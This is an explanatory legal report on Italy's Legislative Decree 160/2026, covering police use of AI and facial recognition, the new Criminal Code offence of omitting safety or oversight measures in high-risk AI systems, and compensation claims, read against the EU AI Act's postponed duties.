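# Italy's Legislative Decree 160/2026 on police use of AI, AI crimes and compensation for harm

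## What the decree is and the law it builds on

Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 is an Italian law on artificial intelligence, in force since 30 September 2026. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes law firms' notes, divide it into three parts. The first sets the conditions under which police may use AI, including facial recognition. The second makes it a crime to omit safety or oversight measures in high-risk AI systems, or to tamper with such systems, if doing so endangers people or the State. Companies as well as individuals can face punishment for this crime. The third gives people harmed by AI new ways to get evidence and prove a claim for compensation.

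Much of the decree relies on the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The new crime applies only to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The main help for injured people is a presumption about what caused the harm, which depends on a breach of an AI Act duty. The Domani article *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* (2026) describes the AI Act as essentially regulatory (duties, bans, risk procedures) and the Italian crime as an extra layer for especially serious safety failures.

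### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds people in every member state without needing a national law. It has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. It sorts AI systems by risk, and another note on Mondaq lists four classes.

The practices that Article 5 prohibits are at the top. They include AI that manipulates or deceives people or exploits their vulnerabilities, social scoring (rating people by their conduct or character and treating them worse for it), some kinds of predictive policing, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Two of the bans directly affect police databases. Nobody may use AI to build a facial recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, or to infer a person's political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation from bodily data.

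Real-time biometric identification means comparing people's faces or other bodily traits with a database, at a distance, as cameras film them. Article 5 of the AI Act forbids police to do this in public spaces except to search for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or another serious threat to life, or to find suspects of listed serious offences. Even then, a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority must authorise the use beforehand, according to *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026) by the Italian technology firm noze. Each member state decides whether its police may rely on these exceptions, and a state that allows them must write the procedure into its own law, as Italy did in this decree.

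High-risk AI systems, the category below prohibited practices, are lawful but subject to strict duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to check the product before sale, as with some medical devices. It can also be high-risk because of its intended use. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control and the administration of justice.

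The duties for high-risk systems cover the whole life of the product. Developers must run a risk management process (Article 9), control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation (Article 11) and build the system to log its own operation (Article 12). Before the system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the legal requirements. Developers must also design for human oversight (Article 14), so that a person can monitor the system, notice faults, and override or stop it. When someone sues for damages, the decree lets an Italian court order a company to hand over the logs, risk files, technical documentation and information on oversight. EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, which complicates several of the decree's provisions.

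Of the two remaining classes, limited-risk systems such as chatbots are subject mainly to transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems such as spam filters are largely unregulated.

The AI Act also divides responsibility by role. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for private, non-professional purposes. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and the employer who uses the program is the deployer. The provider has most of the design and documentation duties. The deployer of a high-risk system has to follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor the system's performance. The decree calls whoever uses an AI system in the course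 of work a "professional user", a term close in meaning to deployer.

### How parliament handed the task to the government

An Italian legislative decree has the same force as an act of parliament, but the government writes it and parliament does not vote on the final text. Article 76 of the Constitution allows parliament to delegate its law-making power to the government for a limited time, on a defined subject, and under principles and criteria that it sets in advance. The cabinet approves a draft, various bodies give opinions on it, the cabinet approves the final text, and the President of the Republic issues it.

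A legislative decree differs from a decree-law, which the government adopts in an emergency without prior delegation and which lapses unless parliament converts it into law within sixty days. The names are easy to confuse, especially in this case. According to the press release in ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026), the cabinet approved a decree-law on public administration in the same session in which it gave the AI decree its final approval.

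The Constitutional Court can strike down any part of the decree that goes beyond what parliament authorised. The wording of the delegation may therefore still matter to defendants and companies after the decree has taken effect.

The government's power to issue the decree comes from Law 132/2025, Italy's general law on AI, which parliament passed in September 2025 and which took effect on 10 October 2025. The official text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), creates some AI crimes directly. Article 26, for example, created the offence of unlawfully spreading deepfakes. It carries one to five years in prison for anyone who causes a person unjust harm by publishing deceptive AI-falsified images, video or voices without that person's consent. Parliament left the government to draft the rules on the safety of AI systems,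 police use and compensation, following instructions in Article 24.

Those instructions are very uneven. On policing, parliament wrote only a single line, asking the government for dedicated rules on the use of AI systems in police activity. It did not specify any crimes, time limits or authority to grant permission. The government had to take its limits from the AI Act, the Constitution and data protection law.

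Parliament was far more specific about unlawful development and use. It asked for separate offences, punishable when intentional or negligent, for failing to adopt or update safety measures in the production, circulation and professional use of AI systems. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the State, though nobody has to have been hurt. In Italian criminal law, "concrete" danger normally means that the prosecution must show a real danger in the case at hand and cannot infer it merely from the breach of a rule.

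The government used less of this mandate than it could have. The new Article 437-bis of the Criminal Code covers only high-risk systems, although parliament had referred to AI systems in general. It punishes negligence only when it is gross, meaning a serious departure from the care required, and punishes professional users only when they deliberately leave out human oversight. However, its danger requirement appears broader than the draft's. The draft required a "concrete danger", according to the legal analysis in Agenda Digitale (2026), while Mondaq and Domani say the published article requires only a "danger". A defendant could reasonably cite the delegation to argue that the danger must still be concrete.

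Parliament also told the government to specify when individuals and companies are liable for AI offences, taking into account how much control they had over the system. For example, a manufacturer that sold a diagnostic tool two years ago cannot stop a hospital from ignoring its warnings, and the hospital cannot change how the manufacturer trained the tool. A rule that treated them alike would punish at least one of them for something it could not control. The final text reflects this criterion most clearly in its separate, narrower provision for professional users.

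For civil claims, Parliament told the government to protect injured people, including by regulating the burden of proof. In an ordinary Italian lawsuit, the claimant has to prove the facts behind the claim, including that the defendant's conduct caused the damage. When the case involves an AI system, the defendant or a supplier the claimant has never dealt with usually holds the relevant records. Parliament told the government to take the AI Act's risk classes and duties into account when shifting that burden, which helps explain why the decree ties its presumption to breaches of the AI Act.

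A further criterion covered tools for blocking and removing unlawfully generated content. Another covered the use of AI in criminal investigations and required the rules to respect the right of defence and the personal data of third parties. Article 24 also forbade any new burden on public finances, so police forces and courts have to apply the decree with their existing staff and money.

### From the June draft to the published text

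The cabinet gave its preliminary approval on 10 June 2026. It examined two AI decrees that day, according to the press release in ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026). The text on policing and liability reached parliament on 24 June as Government Act 418, which the lower house published as *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, Camera dei deputati (2026). This draft differs from the law now in force, so it is not a reliable source for the law's exact wording.

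Three sets of opinions followed. Italy's data protection authority gave its opinion on 14 July. The Unified Conference, where the State meets the regions and local authorities, followed on 20 July. Its *Parere, ai sensi dell’articolo 24, comma 1, della legge 23 settembre 2025*, Conferenza Unificata (2026), covers only Titles I and III of the draft, not the crimes and compensation rules, which were in Title II. Parliament's committees had sixty days to give their opinions, after which the government could have gone ahead without them on the criminal and civil provisions.

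The cabinet gave final approval sooner, on 4 August, forty-one days after the draft reached parliament (some outlets reported 5 August, but noze follows the official press release). By then the government had tightened the rules on facial recognition, the most disputed part of the text, and moved the professional user's failure of oversight into a separate provision. It had also added an article on involving the regions.

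The decree is dated 9 September, appeared in Official Gazette no. 214 on 15 September and took effect on 30 September. The government finished about a month before its delegation was due to expire on 10 October, twelve months after Law 132/2025 took effect.

Its companion, Legislative Decree 179, came closer to the deadline, on 7 October 2026. It covers the powers of national authorities and AI in education and training, and has been in force since 23 October, as In Terris reports in *Competenze e governance dell’IA* (2026). According to Lavori Pubblici's *D.Lgs. 179/2026* (2026), it makes the national cybersecurity agency the general market surveillance authority for AI and has the Agency for Digital Italy appoint and monitor the bodies that assess conformity. It also contains the rules on administrative penalties. A company that breaches the AI Act in Italy may therefore face a regulator's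 investigation under Decree 179, and a criminal charge or a lawsuit from an injured person under Decree 160.

### The gap in EU law on compensation

The AI Act lets authorities fine those who break its rules, but it does not govern compensation for people harmed by an AI system. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability to cover this, but it withdrew the proposal in February 2025, according to Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili*.

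The proposal covered fault-based claims and would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have had to presume that the defendant's fault had led to what the system did or failed to do, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The claimant would still have had to prove that the system's behaviour caused the damage.

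The Italian decree contains both devices in altered form. A court can order the disclosure of evidence on how an AI system works and how people supervised it. The decree also contains a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as proved unless the other side disproves it. As worded, this presumption goes further than the Commission's because it links the breach of an AI Act duty to the damage itself. Agenda Digitale describes this as a national legislator acting alone to fill a gap the EU had left.

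EU law fills part of the "void". The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software and AI systems as products, so a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective one without having been at fault. The decree leaves those claims intact. EU law lacked comparable help for people who sue over fault or breach of contract, perhaps against a hospital or an employer that merely used the system. Italy now offers that help, but only under its own law, so a person harmed by the same product in a case governed by French or German law has to rely on the rules there.

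### What the decree contains

Article numbers in commentaries from June may differ from those in the published decree. For example, the new crime is in Article 14 of the text Agenda Digitale examined but in Article 12 of the published decree. The table uses the published numbering, except in the two rows marked "draft", which follow Government Act 418.

| Part of the decree | Articles | Whom it concerns |
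|---|---|---|
| Human review and oversight of police AI | 3 | Police forces; people affected by their decisions |
| Police research, testing and staff training | 4–6 (draft) | Police forces; universities and companies working with them |
| Labelling and sorting biometric data | 7 (draft) | Police forces; people whose data they hold |
| Real-time biometric identification to prevent crime or find missing people | 8 | Police forces; public prosecutors; people sought |
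| Retrospective facial recognition (searching recorded images for a face) | 10 | Police forces; prosecutors and judges; suspects; people filmed |
| Crime of missing safety or oversight measures, or of tampering (Article 437-bis of the Criminal Code) | 12 | Providers and others who design, train, produce or market high-risk AI; professional users; anyone who tampers |
| Real-time biometric identification in criminal investigations | 13 | Prosecutors; the judges who authorise it; suspects, fugitives and certain victims |
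| Company liability for AI crimes | 15 | Companies and other organisations |
| Compensation claims: evidence, causation and the consumer's local court | 16–19 | Injured people; those they sue; third parties holding evidence |
| Insurance details and direct claims against insurers | 20 | Injured people; insured parties; liability insurers |

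## Deciding whether a system and its user are covered

The decree's new crime concerns only high-risk AI systems, its police rules concern only police forces, and its compensation rules concern AI systems in general. Which of these apply depends first on whether the product is an AI system, then on whether it is high-risk, and then on the person's role.

For example, a company might sell a city software that monitors its roads through cameras and sensors and automatically changes the traffic lights to improve traffic flow. The city's traffic department runs the software from a control room, where an operator can return any junction to fixed timings. A neighbouring city buys a cheaper product from the same company. It analyses the same kind of data and reports on congestion, but it isn't connected to the lights.

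### Is it an AI system?

The decree uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system. The draft that Italy's Chamber of Deputies published refers to Article 3 of the AI Act twice, once for policing and once for crimes and compensation. In substance, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

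Inference distinguishes AI from ordinary software. Software that has learned from past traffic how to time traffic lights is an AI system. A controller that gives each street forty seconds of green, or that turns a light green whenever a sensor detects a car, is not, because it only carries out rules that an engineer wrote in full. If the simple controller fails and two cars collide, the injured drivers cannot rely on the decree when they sue, and nobody can be charged under Article 437-bis.

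### Is it high-risk?

Article 6 of the AI Act gives two routes into the high-risk class. The first is for regulated products and has two conditions. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. That product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. Software that reads brain scans for signs of a stroke will usually meet both conditions. A product that its manufacturer may certify alone does not meet the second condition, however sophisticated its AI. The same conditions apply whether the company sells the AI component inside the product or separately.

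The second route depends on what the system is for. One of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III is as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including road traffic. A safety component is, roughly, a part whose failure can put people in danger. The first city's software is high-risk by this route. *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale*, an article on the Italian news site Open, reports that the European Commission has used the same example. The Commission treats a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights automatically as high-risk, because a malfunction can endanger people, but not one that uses live data only to analyse and optimise traffic flows without intervening in them.

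A product between the two is harder to classify. Suppose the analysis software proposes new timings every morning and an engineer loads them into the controllers. If the engineer checks each proposal, a bad one endangers nobody by itself. If the department has loaded the proposals unread for months, the software is in practice setting the lights. According to Mondaq's *AI Act*, a note on the published decree, classification depends on the system's intended purpose and on how people actually use it. The department therefore could not rely on a sales brochure that describes the product as "analysis" software.

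Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it has little influence on the decision. This exception is meant for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as sorting incoming documents by type. It never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that evaluates them by automatically processing their personal data.

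Companies have to check their AI systems one at a time, because a company's line of business does not determine whether its systems are high-risk. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, an article for a criminal-law journal written before the final text appeared, points out that a manufacturer or retailer far from any sensitive sector may still use a high-risk system, for instance in recruitment. But a hospital or an electricity company may use plenty of AI that is not high-risk.

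#### Does the crime cover both annexes?

Article 2 of the draft defined a high-risk system as one that Article 6 classifies as such "in conjunction with" Annex III, and left out Annex I. If that definition applied to the new crime, the crime would not cover AI in medical devices or lifts.

The definition of "high-risk AI system" in Article 2 of the draft almost certainly does not govern the crime. Article 2 limited its definitions to "this title", the one on policing. For the title on crimes and compensation, Article 11 adopted the definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act. Article 3 does not define "high-risk AI system", so a court has to turn to Article 6 and both of its routes to high-risk status. Rinaldini reads the draft this way, and Mondaq gives the same answer for the published decree, naming Annexes I and III. Under the opposite reading, a crime about danger to life would oddly cover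 software that ranks job applicants but not software that controls a surgical device.

### A CV-screening tool and an office chatbot

Suppose a furniture company uses software that reads applicants' CVs and ranks them. Annex III lists recruitment as a sensitive use, and ranking people by their personal data is profiling, so the exception is not available and the tool is high-risk. A simpler program that only files applications under the right vacancy might qualify for the exception, provided it does not evaluate anyone.

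Italian employment law treats CV screening more leniently, which may cause confusion. Under the companion Decree 179, a person with real authority must make the final decision to hire or dismiss someone or change the terms of their job. According to Mondaq, this rule does not cover searching for and selecting candidates, even when the software eliminates an applicant. The employer must tell applicants about the system beforehand, and a rejected applicant can ask for an intelligible explanation that involves a person. An employer that complies fully with Decree 179 may still be using a high-risk system, because the decree does not affect the tool's class under the AI Act.

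An office chatbot that drafts emails and answers questions about holiday policy is a limited-risk system only while the office uses it for such tasks. If the personnel manager pastes in CVs and asks for the best five candidates, she is using the chatbot for the same purpose as the screening tool. Under the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its new provider, so the furniture company would take on a developer's duties for software it did not build. It is less clear whether the company would also count as a developer for criminal purposes, since Article 437-bis refers to designing, training, producing and marketing a system and does not use the word "provider".

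### What role does the person have?

The first paragraph of Article 437-bis concerns the people who make and sell a high-risk system. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it applies to "anyone" who omits human oversight measures or the technical safety measures required for design, training, production or placing on the market. For the traffic lights, this could be the company's chief engineer, the manager who approved the release, or a subcontractor who trained the model.

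Meta, a large AI developer, objected to the word "anyone" while parliament was examining the draft. Its submission to two committees of the lower house, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell’AI Act*, contrasts the word with the AI Act, which gives each operator separate duties according to its role and its control over the system. Meta feared that several companies in one group could face charges for the same omission even if only one of them controlled the system. It asked parliament to limit the crime to the roles defined in the AI Act and to people with actual operational control. Meta has an obvious interest in a narrower crime, but parliament had also instructed the government to take account of control.

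The government partly addressed the objection. The draft had put "professional use" in the same paragraph as design and production, so a hospital or a city faced the same rule as the developer, including for gross negligence. The published article covers professional users in a separate fourth paragraph, which applies only to intentional failures of human oversight. It keeps the word "anyone" for everyone else.

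Mondaq equates the professional user, meaning anyone who uses the system in the course of work, with the AI Act's "deployer". This reading is sensible, but it is the commentators' own, since the Italian text of the AI Act keeps the English word "deployer" and does not use "utilizzatore professionale". Domani gives the example of a bank that uses a high-risk system to take important decisions. The bank must check that the supplier designed the system properly and also organise human supervision of its own use.

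In the traffic example, the city is the professional user. If it deliberately left the control room unstaffed to save on salaries, whoever made that decision could face a charge under the fourth paragraph. A driver at the junction is affected by the system but is not a user of it. A city that builds the software itself has both roles, and its developers come under the stricter first paragraph. The rule on tampering applies regardless of role, so it covers both a hacker and a disgruntled technician.

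#### Are lawyers professional users?

According to the legal news service NT+ Diritto, Italy's union of criminal lawyers (Unione delle Camere penali italiane) asked the government in June whether "professional use" in the draft could cover professionals who use AI in their work, "including lawyers".

The final text settles only indirectly whether lawyers are covered. Commentators' accounts of the fourth paragraph do not suggest an exemption for lawyers or any other profession, so a lawyer who uses a high-risk system at work is a professional user like anyone else. But few of the tools that lawyers use are high-risk. The entry on justice in Annex III covers AI that helps a judicial authority, or someone acting for it, to research and interpret facts and law. It does not cover a lawyer's use of a chatbot to find case law for a client, though it might cover a judge's use of similar software.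 A law firm is more likely to use high-risk AI when it recruits staff. Even then, a partner would have to intentionally omit oversight and thereby endanger someone's life or safety, or the security of the State, which is hard to imagine in recruitment.

### Which part of the decree follows?

Article 437-bis can apply to a high-risk system, but that classification is far from enough for a conviction. The AI Act classes many systems as high-risk because they threaten fundamental rights, such as equal treatment at work, whereas Article 437-bis protects life, safety and the security of the State. Using a CV-ranking tool that systematically rejects women may break several laws, but it does not normally put anyone in physical danger. The same is largely true of Domani's bank.

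Whether the police rules apply depends on who is using the system. In the draft, they applied to the police forces named in Article 16 of Law 121/1981, which include the State Police, the Carabinieri and the Guardia di Finanza (the financial police). Municipal police, who manage traffic in many Italian cities, are not on that list. If the State Police searched a city's traffic cameras for a suspect's face, they would have to follow the police rules, even though the city's traffic department does not. Some of these rules, such as human review of results, apply to all police AI. Others apply only to high-risk systems, and the draft's narrower definition, which uses Annex III alone, matters only for those rules.

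The compensation rules differ in scope, according to Mondaq's description of the published Articles 16 to 19. A court can order the disclosure of evidence in any claim for damage caused in the use of an AI system, whether or not the system is high-risk. The presumption about what caused the damage also requires a breach of a duty in the AI Act. Disclosure may be less useful for systems that are not high-risk, however, because the AI Act doesn't require them to have the documents the decree names, such as logs and risk management files. Someone harmed by an office chatbot can ask for evidence of how it works, but its developer may never have kept such files.

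| System | High-risk? | Crime under Article 437-bis | Disclosure of evidence | Presumption of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that controls traffic lights | Yes (Annex III) | Possible | Available | After a breach of an AI Act duty; the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Software that only analyses traffic | No | Excluded | Available | Rarely relevant, as few AI Act duties apply |
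| CV-ranking tool | Yes (Annex III) | Possible in theory, but danger to life or safety is unlikely | Available | As for the traffic lights |
| Office chatbot | No | Excluded | Available | After a breach of a duty that applies to it, such as transparency |

### Which safety measures are required before the EU duties start?

The decree took effect before the AI Act's high-risk duties, on which much of it seems to rest. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, had postponed those duties less than ten weeks earlier. Diritto Bancario (2026), an Italian banking-law journal, dates the regulation to 8 July and its entry into force to 27 July 2026. According to Mondaq, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including traffic lights and CV screening, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices.

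The regulation kept the AI Act's risk-based structure, so the classification set out above still generally applies. But it changed the wording and scope of some duties and amended the EU's separate regulations on civil aviation and machinery. A company that classified an aircraft system or an industrial machine before July 2026 should reclassify it.

Under the original timetable, the Annex III duties would have started on 2 August 2026, eight weeks before the decree. That date was still in the law when the Italian government approved its draft on 10 June. When the government gave final approval on 4 August, it knew of the postponement, and Meta had raised the problem with parliament. Article 21 of the draft contained a transitional rule for policing, under which any police provision that depends on the AI Act follows the AI Act's own dates. The draft had no such rule for the crime or for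 compensation, and the accounts of the published decree mention none.

#### What this means for prosecutions

For the crime, much depends on the word "previste", which means "provided for" or "required". Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), the Italian version of the note on the published text, uses it to describe the technical safety measures for the design, training, production or marketing of high-risk systems. As summarised there, the article on the crime does not say which law has to require these measures.

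On the narrowest reading, a measure is required only if the AI Act requires it. Suppose that in March 2027 the traffic software gives a green light to two crossing streams of cars because the company never tested what happens when a sensor fails. The AI Act's risk management duty is not yet binding, so on this reading no required measure is missing and there is no crime under the first paragraph. Prosecutors could still charge ordinary offences, such as negligent homicide if someone died. A defendant might even argue that no system is high-risk yet, because the AI Act's original timetable gave a later starting date to Article 6(1), the rule that classifies regulated products, as well as to the duties that follow from it. The prosecution would reply that Italian law may borrow a definition from an EU regulation already in force, whatever the starting date of the duties.

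The narrow reading has constitutional support. Article 25 of the Constitution allows punishment only under a law in force before the act, and people must be able to tell from that law what it forbids. Meta argued that the draft gave no objective measure of a suitable safeguard, so defendants would learn the standard only at trial. The technical standards meant to fill in the AI Act's duties are late, and the Council of the EU mentions the delay in the text of the amending regulation. But the narrow reading leaves most of the first paragraph without effect for over a year, and for almost two years for medical devices. The government could have expressly delayed when the crime takes effect, as its draft did for parts of the police rules.

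A broader reading includes safety measures required by any rule that already binds the company. Medical device law, for example, already requires risk controls, regardless of when the AI Act's obligations take effect. For the traffic lights, prosecutors would look for an existing rule on signal controllers or product safety that required the company to prevent conflicting green lights. They could bring the March 2027 case if they found such a rule, but otherwise the charge would fail.

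The broadest reading relies on the article's requirement that the measures be "suited" to preventing malfunctions. With experts' help, a court would assess what a competent developer would have done, and could use the AI Act as a guide even before its duties apply. Rinaldini accepts that those duties can be a relevant standard for a company's safeguards, though she does not discuss the postponement. She also warns that even a careful operator may be unable to foresee how a complex system will behave, and hopes that courts will not turn gross negligence into liability without fault.

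Of the three readings, the one that relies on rules already in force seems to fit the text best. If every suitable measure counted, the word "previste" would add nothing. If only the AI Act counted, the government would have brought a crime into force with almost no technical omission to punish. Under the reading that fits best, though, a maker of medical devices is exposed to prosecution now, while the developer of a new kind of system with no safety rules of its own may not be until December 2027. Meta had proposed wording that would have settled the issue by requiring a breach of a duty "specifically applicable" to the accused person under the AI Act. Neither version of Mondaq's summary includes such a condition.

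Other parts of the article depend less on the timetable. Tampering requires a high-risk system and a resulting danger, but no breach of a required measure, so a hacker who interferes with the traffic lights can face prosecution today. It is less certain whether the rule on human oversight already applies. In Mondaq's summary, "previste" describes only the technical measures, not the oversight measures, which suggests that a prosecutor could already charge a city that deliberately left its control room empty. But another note on Mondaq refers to the "legally required" oversight measures of a professional user. If that reading is right, the city could argue that the AI Act requires no such measures until December 2027.

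#### What this means for compensation

The presumption of causation leaves less room for argument, because it requires a breach of an AI Act duty, and nobody can breach a duty that does not yet bind them. A driver injured in March 2027 cannot rely on the company's failure to carry out risk management under the AI Act, and has to prove the cause of the crash in the ordinary way. If the crash happened in March 2028, the driver could invoke the presumption, provided the duty applied to that system and the company had failed to meet it. The decree refers to duties "provided for" by the AI Act, which has provided for them since 2024, but it also requires a "violation", so a claimant would have a weak case for applying the presumption before the duties bind.

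Some people can already rely on the presumption, because the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act have applied since February 2025. The postponed deadlines that Mondaq lists concern only high-risk systems. For example, someone harmed because a company used AI to exploit their disability could use the presumption now.

Disclosure does not depend on a breach, so the driver injured in March 2027 can already ask the court to order the company and the city to hand over evidence about the software. But the AI Act does not yet require the company to build in automatic logs, and a court cannot order anyone to produce a record that never existed. Until December 2027, a city buying such software would be wise to require those logs in the contract.

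## Using AI in everyday police work

Article 3 of the decree applies to every AI system that the police forces use, whether it types up interviews or searches for faces. Officers may use the output as support, but they must make the decision themselves. When the cabinet approved the draft in June, the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, called AI "a support tool, not an automated policeman", according to Italy News' *Decree regulating police use of AI approved*.

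Under the draft published by the Camera dei deputati, a qualified person must review an AI result before the police rely on it in an act or measure that affects someone's legal position. The force must document the review so that others can trace it later. LSDI's *Decreto IA in vigore* (2026) describes the same documented check in the decree now in force. The detail that each force designates its own reviewers through its internal procedures comes only from the draft. In its August newsletter on the final text, the police union SIAP (2026), summarising the government's press release, adds that a decision that harms someone cannot be based on automated processing alone.

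### From a transcript to a signed order

Suppose someone throws a bottle at a football match and injures a spectator. The police record an interview with a steward, who says he did not see a certain fan throw the bottle. The software that transcribes the recording leaves out the word "not".

An officer can use the raw transcript to decide what to look at next, such as the camera footage of that fan's row. No review is necessary at this stage, because looking at footage the police already hold does not change the fan's legal position. But the police also want to ban him from stadiums. The *questore*, the head of the State Police in a province, can do this by order, without going to a judge. A designated reviewer has to check the steward's sentence before it goes into that order, and a serious check means listening to the recording.

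The reviewer then has to leave a record of the review. The draft does not prescribe a form, so a force could satisfy this requirement with anything from a detailed log to a ticked box. If the fan challenges the ban a year later, the court won't be able to tell from a ticked box whether anyone listened to the steward. A useful record would identify the recording, the software version and the reviewer, and show what the reviewer compared and corrected.

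The draft preserves the decision-making powers of police officers, so the questore still has to decide whether the evidence justifies a ban, and the reviewer vouches only for the transcript. If the software matches the fan to a database record of an existing ban under a slightly different name, the reviewer should also check that match by opening both records and comparing the birth dates, photographs or fingerprints.

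The draft does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the investigating officer, who may want the match to be right. It also does not define "acts and measures". If "acts" means only written documents, a patrol could stop and search a man because of an unreviewed alert, and the review would take place when an officer writes the report. The better reading includes the stop itself, since it restricts the man's liberty, but the wording is unclear.

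### Which tools do the police use?

The Interior Ministry's school for advanced police training has published a guide to the subject, *L'intelligenza artificiale al servizio della sicurezza e la gestione del rischio* (Vanni, Corrado and colleagues, 2026). Its chapter on security covers facial recognition, identikit pictures, artificial ageing of faces, emotion recognition, database analysis, searches of open sources and social media, predictive policing, assessments of how dangerous a person is, automated monitoring of an area, and automatic completion of service paperwork.

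The list surveys what AI can do for the police in general. The guide also looks at France, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. It links two items on the list to Italy by name: S.A.R.I., the police system for searching images of faces, and CRAIM, a unit of the ministry's public security department that appears under open-source and social media searches. The other items may or may not be in use in Italy.

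The draft requires a review of the results whether or not a system is high-risk. Under Annex III of the AI Act, a program that estimates someone's risk of offending, or of becoming a victim, is high-risk, while one that fills in forms usually isn't. For high-risk systems, the draft also requires effective human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, by staff with the necessary skills and training. Someone overseeing a risk-assessment program should notice if it starts to rate everyone in one district as dangerous, and be able to stop it. A reviewer instead checks one person's rating before it goes into a measure.

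### Does a human check catch the errors?

A human reviewer may accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *L'Ia alle forze di polizia, il rischio di normalizzare la sorveglianza biometrica*, a commentary published by Domani in June, argues that a final human check guarantees nothing without proper training.

Experiments on face matching support that worry. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software picked similar faces from a large passport database, and participants decided whether any of them showed the applicant. They made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Highly trained and experienced facial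 examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

That experiment measured how well people check a list, but it did not isolate the influence of the machine's output. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) came closer in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asking 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw an earlier decision on whether the two faces matched, supposedly made by a computer or by another person. Seeing this decision changed how similar the faces had to look before volunteers would call them a match, but it did not make volunteers worse at telling faces apart. It made no difference whether they thought a computer or a person had made the decision, so the problem may be wider than trust in machines.

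Volunteers in an experiment have less at stake than police officers, and comparing faces is a different task from checking transcripts. Still, the results suggest a simple precaution, which is to have reviewers compare the two faces, or listen to the recording, before they see the software's answer. The draft leaves the procedure to each force, so forces could do this but would not have to.

#### What officers have to learn

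Article 6 of the draft requires each force to run AI courses at its own training institutes. The courses must teach officers how the systems work, what they can do, and where they are biased or make errors, especially in biometric recognition and predictive analysis. They must also teach officers to interpret results critically, understand their legal and ethical responsibilities, and recognise cybersecurity risks. For high-risk systems that the police use or plan to use, specific courses must cover errors and bias, critical interpretation and cybersecurity.

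This syllabus is sensible and covers the weakness that the experiments found. But the article sets no minimum hours, requires no test, and does not bar untrained officers from using a system. The passport officers in White's experiment had plenty of practice, which did not help them. A lecture on bias may not help much either, unless reviewers practise on difficult cases and find out which ones they got wrong.

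### What if nobody does the review?

Article 3 of the draft sets no penalty for skipping the review and does not void the resulting measure. The consequences therefore depend on other branches of law and on the kind of measure.

The fan with the stadium ban could ask an administrative court to annul it for breaking the law or resting on an inadequate investigation. Under the general law on administrative procedure, a procedural error does not lead to annulment if the authority had no discretion and would plainly have had to reach the same result. A stadium ban involves discretion, and here the missing review left a false statement in the order, so the fan would have a good case. His case would be weaker if the transcript were accurate.

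A missing review would probably not make the evidence inadmissible in a criminal trial. Italian procedure excludes evidence that the authorities obtained in breach of a legal prohibition, whereas here they failed to carry out a check. The defence would do better to challenge the reliability of the output, and could cite the missing record in support.

An officer could face prosecution under Article 437-bis only in an extreme case, because the omission of oversight has to be intentional and cause danger. A transcription tool is unlikely to be high-risk. But suppose a police office uses software to estimate which victims of domestic violence are in danger, and the head of the office deliberately ends all supervision of the software to save time. If the software wrongly rates a woman as safe and she loses her protection, the office has endangered her life. A prosecutor would still have to show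 that the head omitted oversight of the system, because failing to review a single result may not be enough.

#### The clause against new duties

The draft also contains a clause that could undermine the review duty. Under Article 1(3), the police part creates no obligations beyond those the AI Act sets for AI systems and models used in policing. Article 3(7) repeats this for the activities in Article 3, including the review.

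The AI Act's oversight duties concern high-risk systems. It has no general duty to review AI results, so it does not require a check of an ordinary transcript. For remote biometric identification, it is stricter than the draft because two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National law can exempt the police where it considers this requirement disproportionate.

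A police force could therefore argue that it has to review only what the AI Act requires it to review. On that view, the stadium ban needed no check, and even checks on high-risk systems could wait until December 2027, when the EU duties begin. *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* (Padella, 2026), a commentary hostile to the decree, says the postponement had already weakened the AI Act. If the force is right, the postponement has also suspended much of Italy's own safeguard.

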